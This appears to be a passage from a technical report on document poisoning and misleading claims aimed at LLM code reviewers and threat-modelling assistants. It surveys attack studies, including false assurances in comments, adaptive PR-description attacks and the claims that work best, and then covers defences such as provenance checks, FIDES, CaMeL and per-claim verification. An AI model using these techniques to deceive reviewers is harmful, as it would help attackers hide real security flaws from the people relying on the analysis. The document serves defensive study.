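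It also matters whether a claim is about the whole function or a particular operation. "An expert wrote this" applies to the whole function, so there is no obvious reason for it to affect one operation more than another. Liu and Gao's false assurances concerned particular operations, and the models treated them differently from alarms about particular operations. A simple change in the models' willingness to report flaws would not produce that asymmetry. The sentence about the sandbox is also specific, since it addresses only one threat.

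The experiments also tested claims about earlier checks, similar to the false note at the invoice company that the security team had already reviewed the PDF flaw. When told that an automated analysis had marked the code safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a detection rate about 12 points lower than under a neutral prompt. The drop was about 2 points when it was told only that the code had passed its checks before merging. Neither claim had much effect on GPT-5.2, but it became less likely to flag code when told that an earlier analysis had marked it vulnerable. A team can't assume that the same claim will affect every model in the same direction.

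Some flaws were also easier to hide. Shahriar and colleagues distinguished flaws with a recognisable pattern from flaws that require a reader to follow the program's state through several steps. Information about the author shifted detection by an average of 8.6 points for the first group and 17.0 for the second. Threat modelling is more like finding the second kind, because judging the severity of threat 1 requires combining facts about the PDF library, the worker's permissions and the deployment.

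In their final experiment, Shahriar and colleagues combined several reassuring signals in a simulated review tool. Llama 3.3 then missed 97% of the flaws it had previously found. The figure was 33% for GPT-5.2 and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why one study found almost no effect

Thornton (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one flaw, and added comments claiming, for instance, that security staff had already approved the code. The eight models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The change in detection ranged from −4 to +5 points across the models, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Across the five commercial models, 14 flaws went from found to missed when the comments were added and 13 went from missed to found, which is about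 what chance would produce.

The test could have missed a small effect. Each model judged each program once with the comments and once without, and the test counts only the programs where the result changed. If the comments had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Five changes in the harmful direction and none in the other would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is not significant at the usual 5% level, while six would give 0.031. To produce a significant result, the comments would have needed to hide at least six flaws per hundred, even with no changes in the other direction. The test would have missed an effect of 3 points but would probably have detected one as large as Liu and Gao's 19 points.

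The programs were also easy. Most had 15 to 60 lines, and the commercial models found 89% to 96% of the flaws without comments. The files in the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues had a median length of 707 lines. In a short program the flaw sits close to the comment that denies it, and a model that recognises the pattern has little reason to believe the comment. The exception in Thornton's results fits this explanation, because the flaw that three models missed in the same Java program once it had misleading comments lay in how several authorisation steps worked together. An attacker usually needs to hide only one flaw, so good average results are less reassuring if the attacker can choose a flaw that is hard to detect.

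The studies also differ in who appears to be making the claim. In their controlled test, Alexopoulos and colleagues put the claim of safety in the request, where a model has good reason to take it seriously. Liu and Gao presented their notes as the output of an exact tool. Thornton put the claims in comments inside the code under review, and suggests that models have learned from public code that comments are often wrong. A context document falls between a comment and a request, because an outsider may have written it but the assistant presents it as background. When STRIDE GPT labels a confirmed diagram "authoritative", it makes the diagram's claims more like claims in the request.

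Thornton's comments were fixed in advance and failed, as did the fixed templates in the realistic test by Alexopoulos and colleagues, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had more success in *ALIBI* with comments tailored to the code, which consistently steered models away from correct findings. The proportion of misleading comments in a file may also matter. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) gives a detection rate of 53% for files in which such comments made up less than 1% of the text, and attributes better detection elsewhere partly to suspicious repetition. Thornton's samples could hardly test this case, because even one comment line makes up more than 1% of the lines in a 60-line program.

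A smaller concern is that Thornton counted a flaw as found if the model's answer contained any keyword on a list, so an answer that merely repeated a comment's denial of the flaw could count as a detection. Thornton checked 14 answers about code with the more elaborate comments and found one that did this. The study also included no safe code, so it can't show whether the comments changed how readily the models flagged code in general.

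These results suggest that a crude claim beside an obvious flaw has little effect on a good model, and that a specific, plausible claim has more effect, especially when checking it takes several steps. The sentence about the sandbox is specific and plausible, and a model could not check it using the company's five documents.

### Newer reviewers

Tests on more recent models point to real improvement. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested three earlier attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, using 159 publicly disclosed flaws and allowing up to five attempts at each. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the change and a working exploit confirmed that the flaw remained.

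| What the attacker altered | Source of the attack | Success against Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, revised after each rejection | Alexopoulos and colleagues | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Description, chosen in advance | *SEVRA-BENCH* | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Comments, revised after each rejection | Wu and Nita-Rotaru | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Successes fell from 32 in 33 to 13 in 159. The newer test allowed fewer attempts, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, since every success that Alexopoulos and colleagues had against Claude Code, one of their two tools, came within the newer test's limit. The newer models may be harder to persuade. The reviewers also worked under different conditions. Those in the newer test could run the code and were told to inspect every change independently. In the Claude Code tests, Alexopoulos and colleagues refused the reviewer's requests to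 run code and used each project's own review instructions. Gong and colleagues did not vary these conditions separately, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

Reviewers that better resisted false descriptions were still vulnerable to changes in the code itself. When Gong and colleagues let an attacker change the code between attempts, 20.8% of the flaws got past Sonnet 5 and 15.7% got past GPT-5.5. In a rerun of the attacks that had succeeded against Sonnet 5, the more capable Claude Fable 5.1 still approved 15 of the 33 flawed changes.

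*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) contains the original version of the attack in the table's second row. The researchers reversed 150 real security fixes and wrote 15 misleading descriptions for each, producing 2,250 pull requests. At least one of two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, approved 1,062 of them. The researchers then tested eight review agents on those 1,062 and found a large gap between agents built on proprietary models and those built on models with downloadable weights.

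Even the strongest agents did much worse on some flaws than on others. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 cited the security problem in more than 80% of cases involving SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. For use-after-free flaws, where a program uses memory it has already released, they did so in 30% and 20% of cases, respectively. Finding these flaws usually requires following the program through several steps, which was also true of the flaws that were easiest to hide in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment.

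The newest models in these studies include Fable 5.1, as well as kimi-k3 and the qwen3.7 series, whose dated versions are from May to July 2026. None of the studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The trend gives some reason to expect those models to be better at handling false claims about visible code, but Liu and Gao found falls of 13 to 19 points in several models that were only months old.

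### What carries over to threat models

Melo and colleagues sorted their misleading descriptions partly by where a reviewer could check them. The invoice company's documents could contain claims of each kind.

| Where the evidence is | Possible false claim at the invoice company | Could the assistant check it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the material under review | The parsing worker's code limits the size of each PDF | Yes, if it has the worker's code |
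| Elsewhere in the company's repositories | The upload API removes active content from every PDF | Only if it has that code and looks |
| Outside anything the assistant can read | Operations deployed the worker in a sandbox, or the security team has approved it | No |

Claims of prior approval and invented expert reviews were among the descriptions that most often got past at least one of the two small models. Both refer to evidence the reviewer can't see. Descriptions that presented a change as routine tidying, which a reviewer can check against the code, mostly failed. These results come from small models and don't show how much each description changed the verdict, but they fit the idea that claims are more dangerous when a model can't check them.

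Many of the most important claims in a design document belong in the bottom row of the table because they concern how people deployed a system, who has access to it, and what other teams have done. In Liu and Gao's experiment, deepseek-chat could refute most false assurances when asked to, because it could see the function. A model given only the wiki page could at best report that it can't confirm the claim about the sandbox. Such a claim may succeed at a rate closer to the high rates Lai and Huang found for events after a model's knowledge cutoff than to the low rates for recent code reviewers, but nobody has measured this for threat modelling.

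The asymmetry between assurances and alarms may be smaller when a model reviews design documents instead of code. Models resisted false alarms about code by finding the check that the alarm said was missing. If a poisoned page falsely said that the upload API does not authenticate customers, an assistant without the API's code could not find the check, and it might accept the alarm as readily as an assurance. Burying real threats under false ones could therefore work better on design documents than the code experiments suggest.

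For someone who wants to keep the parsing worker exposed, an assurance still works better than a false alarm because it gives the engineer no reason to investigate. An engineer who investigates a false alarm about the upload API will find that it is wrong and might start to question the rest of the page.

The code experiments mostly count verdicts that change from vulnerable to safe. An attack on a threat model can also succeed by lowering a threat's score while leaving it on the list, which this measure would miss.

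Other differences favour the defender. A code reviewer on a public project explains its objections, and the attacker can use them, whereas an outsider who poisons a document for a private assistant may not even learn that the assistant has read it. Gong and colleagues measured how much feedback helped their own attack on Sonnet 5. The attack succeeded with 6.3% of the flaws on the first attempt. Over five attempts, it succeeded with 11.9% when the attacker learned only whether the reviewer had approved the change, and 20.8% when the attacker also saw where the problem was and why.

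The support agent may be better informed. If the company stores finished threat models on a wiki that all employees can read, the agent can see how the assistant treated threat 1 and edit the page again. If the tool is public, as STRIDE GPT is, the agent could also rehearse on another copy. Alexopoulos and colleagues identify such rehearsal as the attacker's main advantage, because the defender sees only the final result. Rehearsal would be less accurate if the assistant uses private documents, since the attacker would have to guess what else it reads.

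Other documents can also contradict the lie. A comment in a pull request may be the only explanation a reviewer sees, but the invoice company's assistant reads five documents, including the operations ticket, which describes how the team deployed the worker. If the ticket stated that the worker runs directly on a shared server, the model would have a reason to question the design page. But the ticket doesn't mention isolation, and a model could easily take that omission as compatible with a sandbox. Even an explicit contradiction might not be enough, because Shah and Ozgur found that GPT-5 usually failed to resolve such conflicts when a false article came first in its search results. The additional documents would protect the company more if its engineers routinely wrote down which protections a component lacks.

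## Checking where a document came from

The invoice company's assistant can't tell from the design page whether the parsing worker runs in a sandbox, but the company can find out who added the sentence. Provenance is the record of who created a document, who changed it and how it reached the tool. People may hope that it will answer four questions:

- Who wrote this?
- Has it changed since?
- Was that person entitled to say it?
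- Is it true?

Change histories and digital signatures help show who wrote the sentence and whether it was changed later. Whether that person was entitled to write it depends on an access policy that the company has to set, such as a rule that only the operations team may describe the worker's deployment. A provenance record can't establish whether the sentence is true, because an authorized engineer can sign a false statement.

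### Hashes, signatures and histories

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the company stores the hash of the design page after reviewing it, a tool can recompute the hash later and detect any change. The hash doesn't show who made the change, and an attacker who can also replace the stored hash can hide the change.

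A digital signature adds a link to a key. The author of a document D has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signature:

s = Sign(private key, H(D))

Verify(public key, H(D), s) = valid or invalid

Here H(D) is the document's hash. The check succeeds only if D is unchanged and s was produced with the matching private key. A successful check therefore identifies a key, and the company has to know separately who controlled that key when s was produced.

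Git, the version-control system behind most code repositories, uses both techniques. Each commit, or saved set of changes, has an identifier computed from the files, the message, the stated author and the identifier of the previous commit. Altering an old README would therefore change the identifier of every later commit. The author's name is weaker evidence, because Git lets people enter any name. Signing a commit also ties it to a key. However, when someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, which shows only that somebody had logged in to the account.

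Attestations are signed statements about a file or a piece of software. In the open framework in-toto, an attestation identifies its subject by hash and contains a claim of a stated type, for example that a particular build system produced a program from a particular commit. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, recommends formats for attestations and defines levels of protection against tampering. Version 1.2 added a track for source repositories, in which level 2 focuses on history and provenance, and level 3 on continuous enforcement of technical controls. These controls can also protect a README, since it sits in the same repository as the code.

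SLSA's goal for source files is that each accepted version reflects its producer's intent, went through the expected process and has not changed since. This goal doesn't cover whether a file's contents are true. The specification explicitly excludes organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. It also advises against inferring safety from a platform's permission settings, because they are almost impossible to get right and keep right. Confluence's overlapping personal and group permissions are an example.

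The company could combine these mechanisms in an approved list of sources, with each source pinned to a reviewed version:

1. The operations team reviews version 14 of the design page and records its hash.
2. The assistant loads version 14, even if the wiki has a newer one.
3. The tool recomputes the hash and rejects the page if it doesn't match.
4. When someone edits the page, the tool shows the difference to the operations team, which approves or rejects version 15.

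If the support agent's sentence first appears in version 15, the assistant keeps reading version 14 until someone approves the change. With RAG, the list has to control what enters the document store, because the retriever can select any passage in it.

Pinning also delays legitimate corrections. If the operations team removed a sandbox and updated the page, the assistant would keep counting the sandbox as a protection until someone approved the new version. An expiry date on each pinned version would limit that delay but require more reviews.

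### Wiki pages, diagrams and supplier PDFs

These tools grew up around source code, and they fit other documents less well.

| Material | Most useful checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Signed commits, required approvals, attestations | Reviewers may skim the prose |
| Wiki pages | Change history and pinned version numbers | Authors seldom sign edits, so the history is only as reliable as the accounts and the administrators |
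| Diagrams saved as images | A hash of the reviewed file | A hash shows that the image changed, but not that a trust boundary disappeared |
| Supplier PDFs | The supplier's signature and a hash of the reviewed file | Many suppliers don't sign, and extracting the text separates it from the signature |

Diagrams are easier to check if engineers write them in a text-based diagram language and keep them in the repository. If someone deletes the boundary between the file store and the parsing worker, the change then appears as a deleted line in the diff.

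PDFs need more care because the format allows additions after signing. The tool must confirm that the signature covers the whole file. It should do this before extracting the text, then store the file's hash with every extracted passage. A signature also covers any invisible text layer, like the one in Howard's algebra quiz, so an employee who checks only the printed page may approve words that only the model will read. A valid signature also doesn't protect against a dishonest supplier.

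### Labels that follow data through an AI system

Checks on files stop at the model's input, where the design page, the README and the user's request become one sequence of tokens. Information-flow control tracks provenance beyond that point. Software outside the model labels each piece of data, carries the labels to whatever the model derives from it, and checks them before the system acts.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind. Its simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", and combining trusted data with untrusted data gives untrusted data. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, and combined data gets a label listing everyone on either list. If only developers can write to the README, all employees can edit the design page and anyone can publish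 to the vulnerability feed, then a draft based on all three has the label "anyone".

FIDES applies the labels in four steps:

1. A tool reads some data and attaches a label.
2. If the data is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
3. If the task requires the contents, a second, "quarantined" model with no access to tools reads them and returns an answer, which FIDES can restrict to a form such as yes or no.
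4. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, a fixed rule checks whether untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which separates the two models more strictly. The main model receives the user's request and writes a program to carry it out before anything reads the untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts values where needed. Each value has a tag recording where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks those tags before each tool call.

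The reported security results are strong. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. With GPT-4o, they counted 152 genuine successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. The checks reduced usefulness somewhat. With OpenAI's o1 and no attack, FIDES completed 61% of tasks on average across the four settings, while the ordinary agent completed 84% without checks and 44% with them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported 77% of tasks completed under attack for CaMeL, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no successful injections of the kinds CaMeL was designed to stop.

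Later tests found a greater loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL's policy checks blocked every attack, but it completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without the checks. CaMeL also has trouble when a plan has to change halfway through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this, and *DRIFT* (2025), which introduces a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of those six. Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require replanning, and CaMeL performed much worse on them. Threat modelling probably resembles these tasks, because an assistant often discovers a component only while reading about another one.

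CaMeL also requires inputs with a known structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that it became reasonably useful only after the researchers described the format of every tool's output in advance, because the main model writes code to process results it has not seen. Writing that description is a small, one-time job for a banking tool, but a wiki page has no fixed format.

Asking a person to approve blocked actions recovers much of the lost usefulness. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a label-based system that completed 88.2% of its knowledge tasks with human approval available, and 58.8% when it blocked every violation. Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo is weaker evidence for a defence than it was in 2025, because leading models now resist the benchmark's injections without any defence. *APPA* (2026), which proposes another rival system, leaves AgentDojo out of its tests for this reason.

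### Why labels protect actions better than analyses

FIDES and CaMeL intervene before a system takes an action. A threat-modelling assistant mostly writes text, and the harm comes later, when people believe it. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't protect against injections that only change the text of an answer, such as an instruction to praise a particular travel destination. Using only trusted sources would block such text, but they expect this would make the system much less useful. Narisetty and colleagues say that CaMeL's designers also leave these attacks out of scope, and give the example of a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary.

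Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) advises developers to stay with ordinary tools if an agent has no privileged tools and the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That advice is sensible for most agents, but not for a threat-modelling assistant, where the whole danger is a wrong answer.

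Restricting the quarantined model to short answers doesn't help much here either. FIDES can let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an action, on the grounds that one bit is too little to carry an injected instruction. But the support agent needs only one false answer. If the assistant's question is whether the parsing worker runs in a sandbox, and the poisoned page leads the quarantined model to output "yes", threat 1 falls from critical to low.

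Garby and colleagues found a similar limit in their label-based agent, which resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent was following the user's instructions on a file the user had chosen, so labels could have stopped the attack only by making the agent refuse to act on any untrusted file. Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. An assistant that reads a false design page is in much the same position.

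Labels are also only as reliable as the rule that assigns them. Narisetty and colleagues consider this rule the foundation of the approach and found it underspecified in every system they surveyed. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that GitHub's connector for AI agents can now label files from public repositories as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted. This is reasonable protection against strangers, but a false sentence in the invoice company's private README would be labeled trusted. The Agent Framework also treats data as trusted if it comes from a tool that a developer forgot to label.

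Stricter labels would mark every draft as untrusted, because the assistant reads a public vulnerability feed. The warning would appear whether or not anyone had poisoned the design page, so it would not help reviewers choose what to check.

Labels would still be useful if the assistant could act on its own analysis. For example, if it could close security findings in the ticket tracker, a rule could stop it from closing the finding for threat 1 based on a page that any employee can edit. The draft would still be wrong, but a person would have to decide whether to close the finding.

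### Tying each claim to a passage

Provenance is more useful to a reviewer when it applies to single claims. Each time the draft credits a protection, the assistant would name the passage it relied on. The entry for the sandbox might contain:

- the claim, that the parsing worker runs in a sandbox;
- the exact sentence from the design page, with the page's version and hash;
- the person who last changed that sentence, a customer support agent, and the date;
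- the person who approved the change, in this case nobody;
- any other document that makes the same claim independently, in this case none.

A reviewer who saw this entry would have good reason to call the operations team. Without the entry, the sandbox would look like any other plausible detail.

Omitted threats need sources too, but they have no entry to attach one to. The tool could compare each draft with the previous one and cite the passage that led it to remove a threat or lower its severity. For a first draft, it could check all 33 combinations of component and STRIDE category and cite a reason for each one it dismissed. If a poisoned page said that the company had retired the worker, the six dismissals for the worker would all cite that page.

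This only works if the citations are right. The best evidence comes from deep research agents, which search for sources and write reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two measures for them:

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = accurate citations given / all accurate citations possible

In its worked example, four of seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 4/7. Those four cover only four of the ten cases where a source supports a statement, so thoroughness is 4/10. Neither measure counts passages that contradict a statement. If the operations ticket said the worker had no sandbox, a draft could ignore the ticket, cite the design page for the claim that it had one, and still get full marks for that claim.

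*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports figures from two earlier evaluations. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks drawn from real use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. If a threat model has twelve citations, each with an independent 94% chance of being accurate, at least one would be wrong in about 52% of drafts (1 − 0.94¹² ≈ 0.52). At 78%, that rises to 95%. An assistant that reads five documents may do better than one that searches the web, but nobody seems to have measured this for threat models.

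*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as agents searched more deeply, their cited claims became less factually accurate, while superficial measures of citation quality stayed steady. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small model's share of properly supported claims rose from 45% to 58% when it saw more of each source it had retrieved.

Sources are harder to trace when an assistant works in stages. Auspex lists threats from its own description of the system, so a citation to that description would lead the reviewer to text the model wrote instead of the design page. To prevent this, each stage has to pass on the original references. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) offers a method for tracing citation mistakes to the agent responsible, which could help developers find the stage where a reference goes wrong.

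Software can confirm that a quoted sentence exists, as STRIDE GPT does for code. Checking that the sentence supports the claim is harder. For example, a note that the company "plans to isolate the worker" may be quoted accurately, but it isn't evidence that a sandbox exists. The support agent's sentence would pass both checks.

### Three routes for the same false sentence

Suppose the design page says that the parsing worker is isolated and has no network access. An outsider could have written that sentence, in this case a contractor on another project who has a wiki account. An attacker who stole an operations engineer's account could also have written it, or the engineer could have, knowing it was false.

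| Check | Outsider | Stolen account | Authorised engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change history | Shows an unexpected name | Shows the engineer's name | Shows the engineer's name |
| Rule that only operations may describe deployment | Rejects the edit | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Signature from a key on a separate device | Missing | Missing, unless the attacker has the device | Valid |
| Pinned version | Holds the edit for approval | Holds the edit for approval | Holds the edit for approval |
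| Approval by a second person | Likely to stop it | May stop it, especially if the reviewer contacts the engineer | Stops it only if the reviewer knows or checks the deployment |
| Integrity label | Untrusted, if the label depends on the author | Trusted | Trusted |
| Claim-level citation | Leads to someone with no role on the worker | Leads to an engineer who can deny writing it | Leads to an engineer who will defend it |

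The outsider is the easiest to catch, but only if the company's rule on who may edit is stricter than its wiki permissions. If the company relies on Confluence's defaults, neither the contractor's edit nor the support agent's breaks a rule. The change history would show an unexpected name, but someone would have to check it.

If an attacker edits a document from a stolen account, the edit history is misleading because it names an innocent engineer. A signature helps if the signing key is on a device the attacker doesn't have and the tool rejects unsigned edits. Once the company discovers the theft, it can use its records to list every edit made from that account since the theft. If each draft recorded the document versions it used, the company can also find the threat models that relied on those edits.

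The authorised engineer passes every identity and permission check. Only the second approver might stop the sentence, and they would have to know something about the worker that isn't on the page. An honest engineer who made a mistake would leave exactly the same record.

A hostile contributor with genuine credentials put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use. TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack* recounts how someone using the name Jia Tan helped the project's overworked maintainer and in time became co-maintainer. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* attributes Tan's position to a long-term effort to subvert the project. In early 2024, Tan prepared versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained the backdoor. The original maintainer, Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* that Tan created and signed both release packages,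 so anyone who checked the signatures would have found them valid.

Better provenance checks might still have exposed part of the attack. According to Larhzu, the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the project's Git repository, so comparing the release packages with the repository could have revealed it. A hostile engineer at the invoice company would leave no such mismatch, because the false sentence would be in the official copy of the page, under the engineer's own name.

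## Testing a document's claims before the analysis relies on them

A false sentence from an authorised engineer passes every provenance check, so the invoice company also needs a way to test whether the sentence is true. Safeguards differ in how much an unverified claim can still influence the threat model. A warning in the prompt leaves the claim in the model's input and relies on the model to discount it. A separate check can label or remove the claim before the model drafts anything. Comparing the claim with the running system can show whether it is true.

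### Warnings and markers

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction to treat the documents with suspicion. Liu and Gao tried several such instructions on deepseek-chat, using their false notes about C and C++ code. The most promising one presented each assurance as a claim that the model still had to verify. With false assurances in the notes, this instruction raised the share of flawed functions that the model caught from 64% to 82% (p = 0.001 after correction). When they repeated the test on functions they had not used before, detection rose only from 38% to 45% (p = 0.30). The model caught ten flaws that it had missed without the instruction, but missed five that it had caught without it.

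Selection probably explains much of the first result. Liu and Gao had tried four presentations on the same 83 functions and kept the best, which favours whichever one scored well by chance. False assurances also did less harm on the new functions, so there was less to recover. A company that tried ten wordings on its own threat models and kept the best would run the same risk.

Their other instructions did no better. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note improved the result by 11 points, which could have been chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note had no effect on false assurances, even though the line contradicted the note. Citations beside each claim may therefore help a human reviewer more than they help a model, unless someone asks the model to compare each claim with its citation.

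In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a different warning on general questions, using poisoned documents modelled on Hu and colleagues' attack. They told a DeepSeek model to look for contradictions between documents, ignore suspicious information and admit ignorance when sources conflicted. The share of answers that endorsed the false claim fell from 34% to 24%. They conclude that a model can notice a contradiction and still act on the poisoned claim. The evidence for this is somewhat weak, because they also report that the model answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions, so some answers must have counted as both a refusal and an endorsement. This kind of instruction also depends on the documents contradicting each other, and none of the invoice company's other documents mentions a sandbox.

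A tool can also mark which parts of the input came from outside. Thornton describes spotlighting, a family of techniques that set untrusted text apart so that a model can distinguish it from instructions. Spotlighting is designed to counter hidden instructions, and the support agent's sentence contains none. If the marker also labeled the text as unverified, it would be another warning, and Lai and Huang's explicit warning barely helped o4-mini with events it had no prior information about.

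### A separate check for each claim

Liu and Gao had more success when they moved the checking out of the analysis. Their method uses two model calls:

1. The first call receives the function and a numbered list of the claims about it. It labels each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line of code that decides the matter.
2. The second call judges the function. It receives the confirmed claims, the unclear ones with a note that the code did not confirm them, and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

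Having learned from the failed replication, they developed this method on one set of functions, froze it, and tested it once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances in the notes, deepseek-chat caught 66% of the flawed functions with the check and 54% without it. The check led it to catch 23 flaws it had otherwise missed and miss 6 it had otherwise caught. If each of those 29 changes had been equally likely to go either way, as they would be if the check made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would have been about 0.002. Accuracy with true notes did not change. For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points (15 more flaws caught, 7 newly missed), which could be chance.

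Showing the refuted claims worked better than deleting them. During development, the full method raised detection by 13 points, while a version that silently removed the refuted claims raised it by 6. The researchers suggest that explicitly stating the contradiction corrects the model in a way that leaving the claim out does not. An assistant that found evidence against the sandbox should therefore drop the claim and include that evidence in the input for the draft.

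When Liu and Gao ran the check on the original set of functions, it confirmed 10% of the false assurances. It rejected only 2% of the true assurances but 45% of the true warnings. In a threat model, a true warning might be that the parsing worker can read the whole file store, and losing it would be as bad as believing in the sandbox. The company could avoid this by letting the check remove claims of protection but not reported weaknesses.

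A larger difficulty is that nobody can tell from the company's five documents whether the worker has a sandbox, so the correct label for that claim would be "unclear". The label is still useful for listing claims that somebody has to test outside the documents, but the analyst still wouldn't know how to score threat 1.

Checking claims one at a time also misses documents that mislead by selection, such as the operations ticket that accurately lists the worker's restrictions but leaves out its access to the file store. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, using 210 controversial questions. They added factually correct documents that argued for only one side. When these made up about 19% of the relevant collection, all four models tested shifted their answers towards that side.

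Their remedy was to require two sources in favour, two against and one neutral for each answer. This reduced the shift in every setting. System documentation rarely has sides to balance, but the company could apply the same idea by requiring answers to the same questions about every component, such as which files it can read, which networks it can reach and who can send it data. The ticket's omission would then appear as an unanswered question.

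### Withholding the claim

A claim that the model never sees can't influence the draft. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this on the 32 flawed code changes that had got past two AI reviewers when accompanied by misleading text. Deleting the pull-request description alone restored detection in 16 cases, and deleting the commit message and code comments as well restored it in 12 more. The remaining four also passed review with no misleading text, so the attack had not caused those failures.

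Removing a false claim from one place may not be enough if it is repeated elsewhere. In the first result, deleting the description was enough in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code, but in only 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit, the other reviewer. CodeRabbit also picked up the false claim from the commit message and the comments. In one case the comments alone were enough to mislead it, and in another the commit message alone was enough. An insider at the invoice company who repeated the isolation claim on the design page, in the diagram and in the ticket would create the same problem. *ALIBI* similarly found that filtering out claims the code can't verify protected code reviewers better than telling them to distrust such claims.

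Removing the description works unusually well in code review because the reviewer still has the code. But if the company withheld the design page, its assistant would lose the best account of what each component may access. It would make more sense to remove only the sentences that describe a protection as being in place, a threat as less likely, or something as out of scope.

Even withholding a document's assurances has a drawback, because most of them are true. When Liu and Gao removed every assurance from accurate notes, the share of flawed functions that deepseek-chat caught fell by 10 percentage points. Thornton found that stripping comments from code made weaker models worse at finding flaws. In a threat model, the usual result would be false alarms. If the design page lists ten protections and only nine exist, withholding all ten removes one false assurance but makes the threats that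 the other nine address look worse than they are.

Cordon-MAS withholds claims more selectively. One model instance reads the documents and reduces them to short factual claims. A second stage scores the claims, and the instance that writes the answer sees only those that pass. The risk score for a claim *c* is:

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

I(c) measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. S(c) is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The system rejects any claim that scores above 0.65. If the sandbox claim has an I(c) of 0.8 and an S(c) of 0, its score is 0.8 and it never reaches the writer. If an insider planted the claim in a second document and half of the related claims then agreed with it, the score would fall to 0.4 and the claim would pass.

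Yu and colleagues report that this system endorsed the false claim in 2.1% of cases across five sets of questions, compared with 27.5% for undefended RAG. The samples were small, and on one set the rate was 2% in one random sample and 26.5% in another. When several poisoned documents supported one another, the false claim got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. With no attack, the system declined to answer 40% of questions, and 60% on the set that required combining facts from different documents.

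The formula also treats warnings and assurances alike, which is a drawback for threat modelling. Only the design page states that the worker can read the whole file store. That fact strongly influences threat 1 and has no support elsewhere, so the system could reject it for the same reason it rejects the sandbox. A threat-modelling assistant would need to require support for claimed protections but accept weaknesses without it.

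### Comparing the claim with the deployed system

The company has to inspect the worker to settle whether the sandbox exists. Searching for more documents is a weaker check. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a defence that retrieves a second round of evidence, excluding the documents that produced the first answers, but notes that the new evidence can also be poisoned because it comes from the same collection. For this purpose, evidence is independent only if the person who wrote the claim could not also have written the evidence.

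The support agent can edit the wiki but can't change how the worker runs, so the worker's actual settings would qualify. "Isolated" is too vague to compare with a setting, so the first step is to break the sentence into statements that a program or an engineer can test.

| Statement to test | Where to look | What the company would find |
|---|---|---|
| The worker can't open outgoing connections | The firewall rules that apply to it, and an attempted connection to a harmless test address | The rules allow outgoing traffic, and the connection succeeds |
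| The worker runs in a sandbox | The settings of the running process or container | No restrictions beyond the defaults |
| A hijacked worker could reach only the file it is processing | The permissions of the worker's account on the file store | The account can read every customer's invoices |

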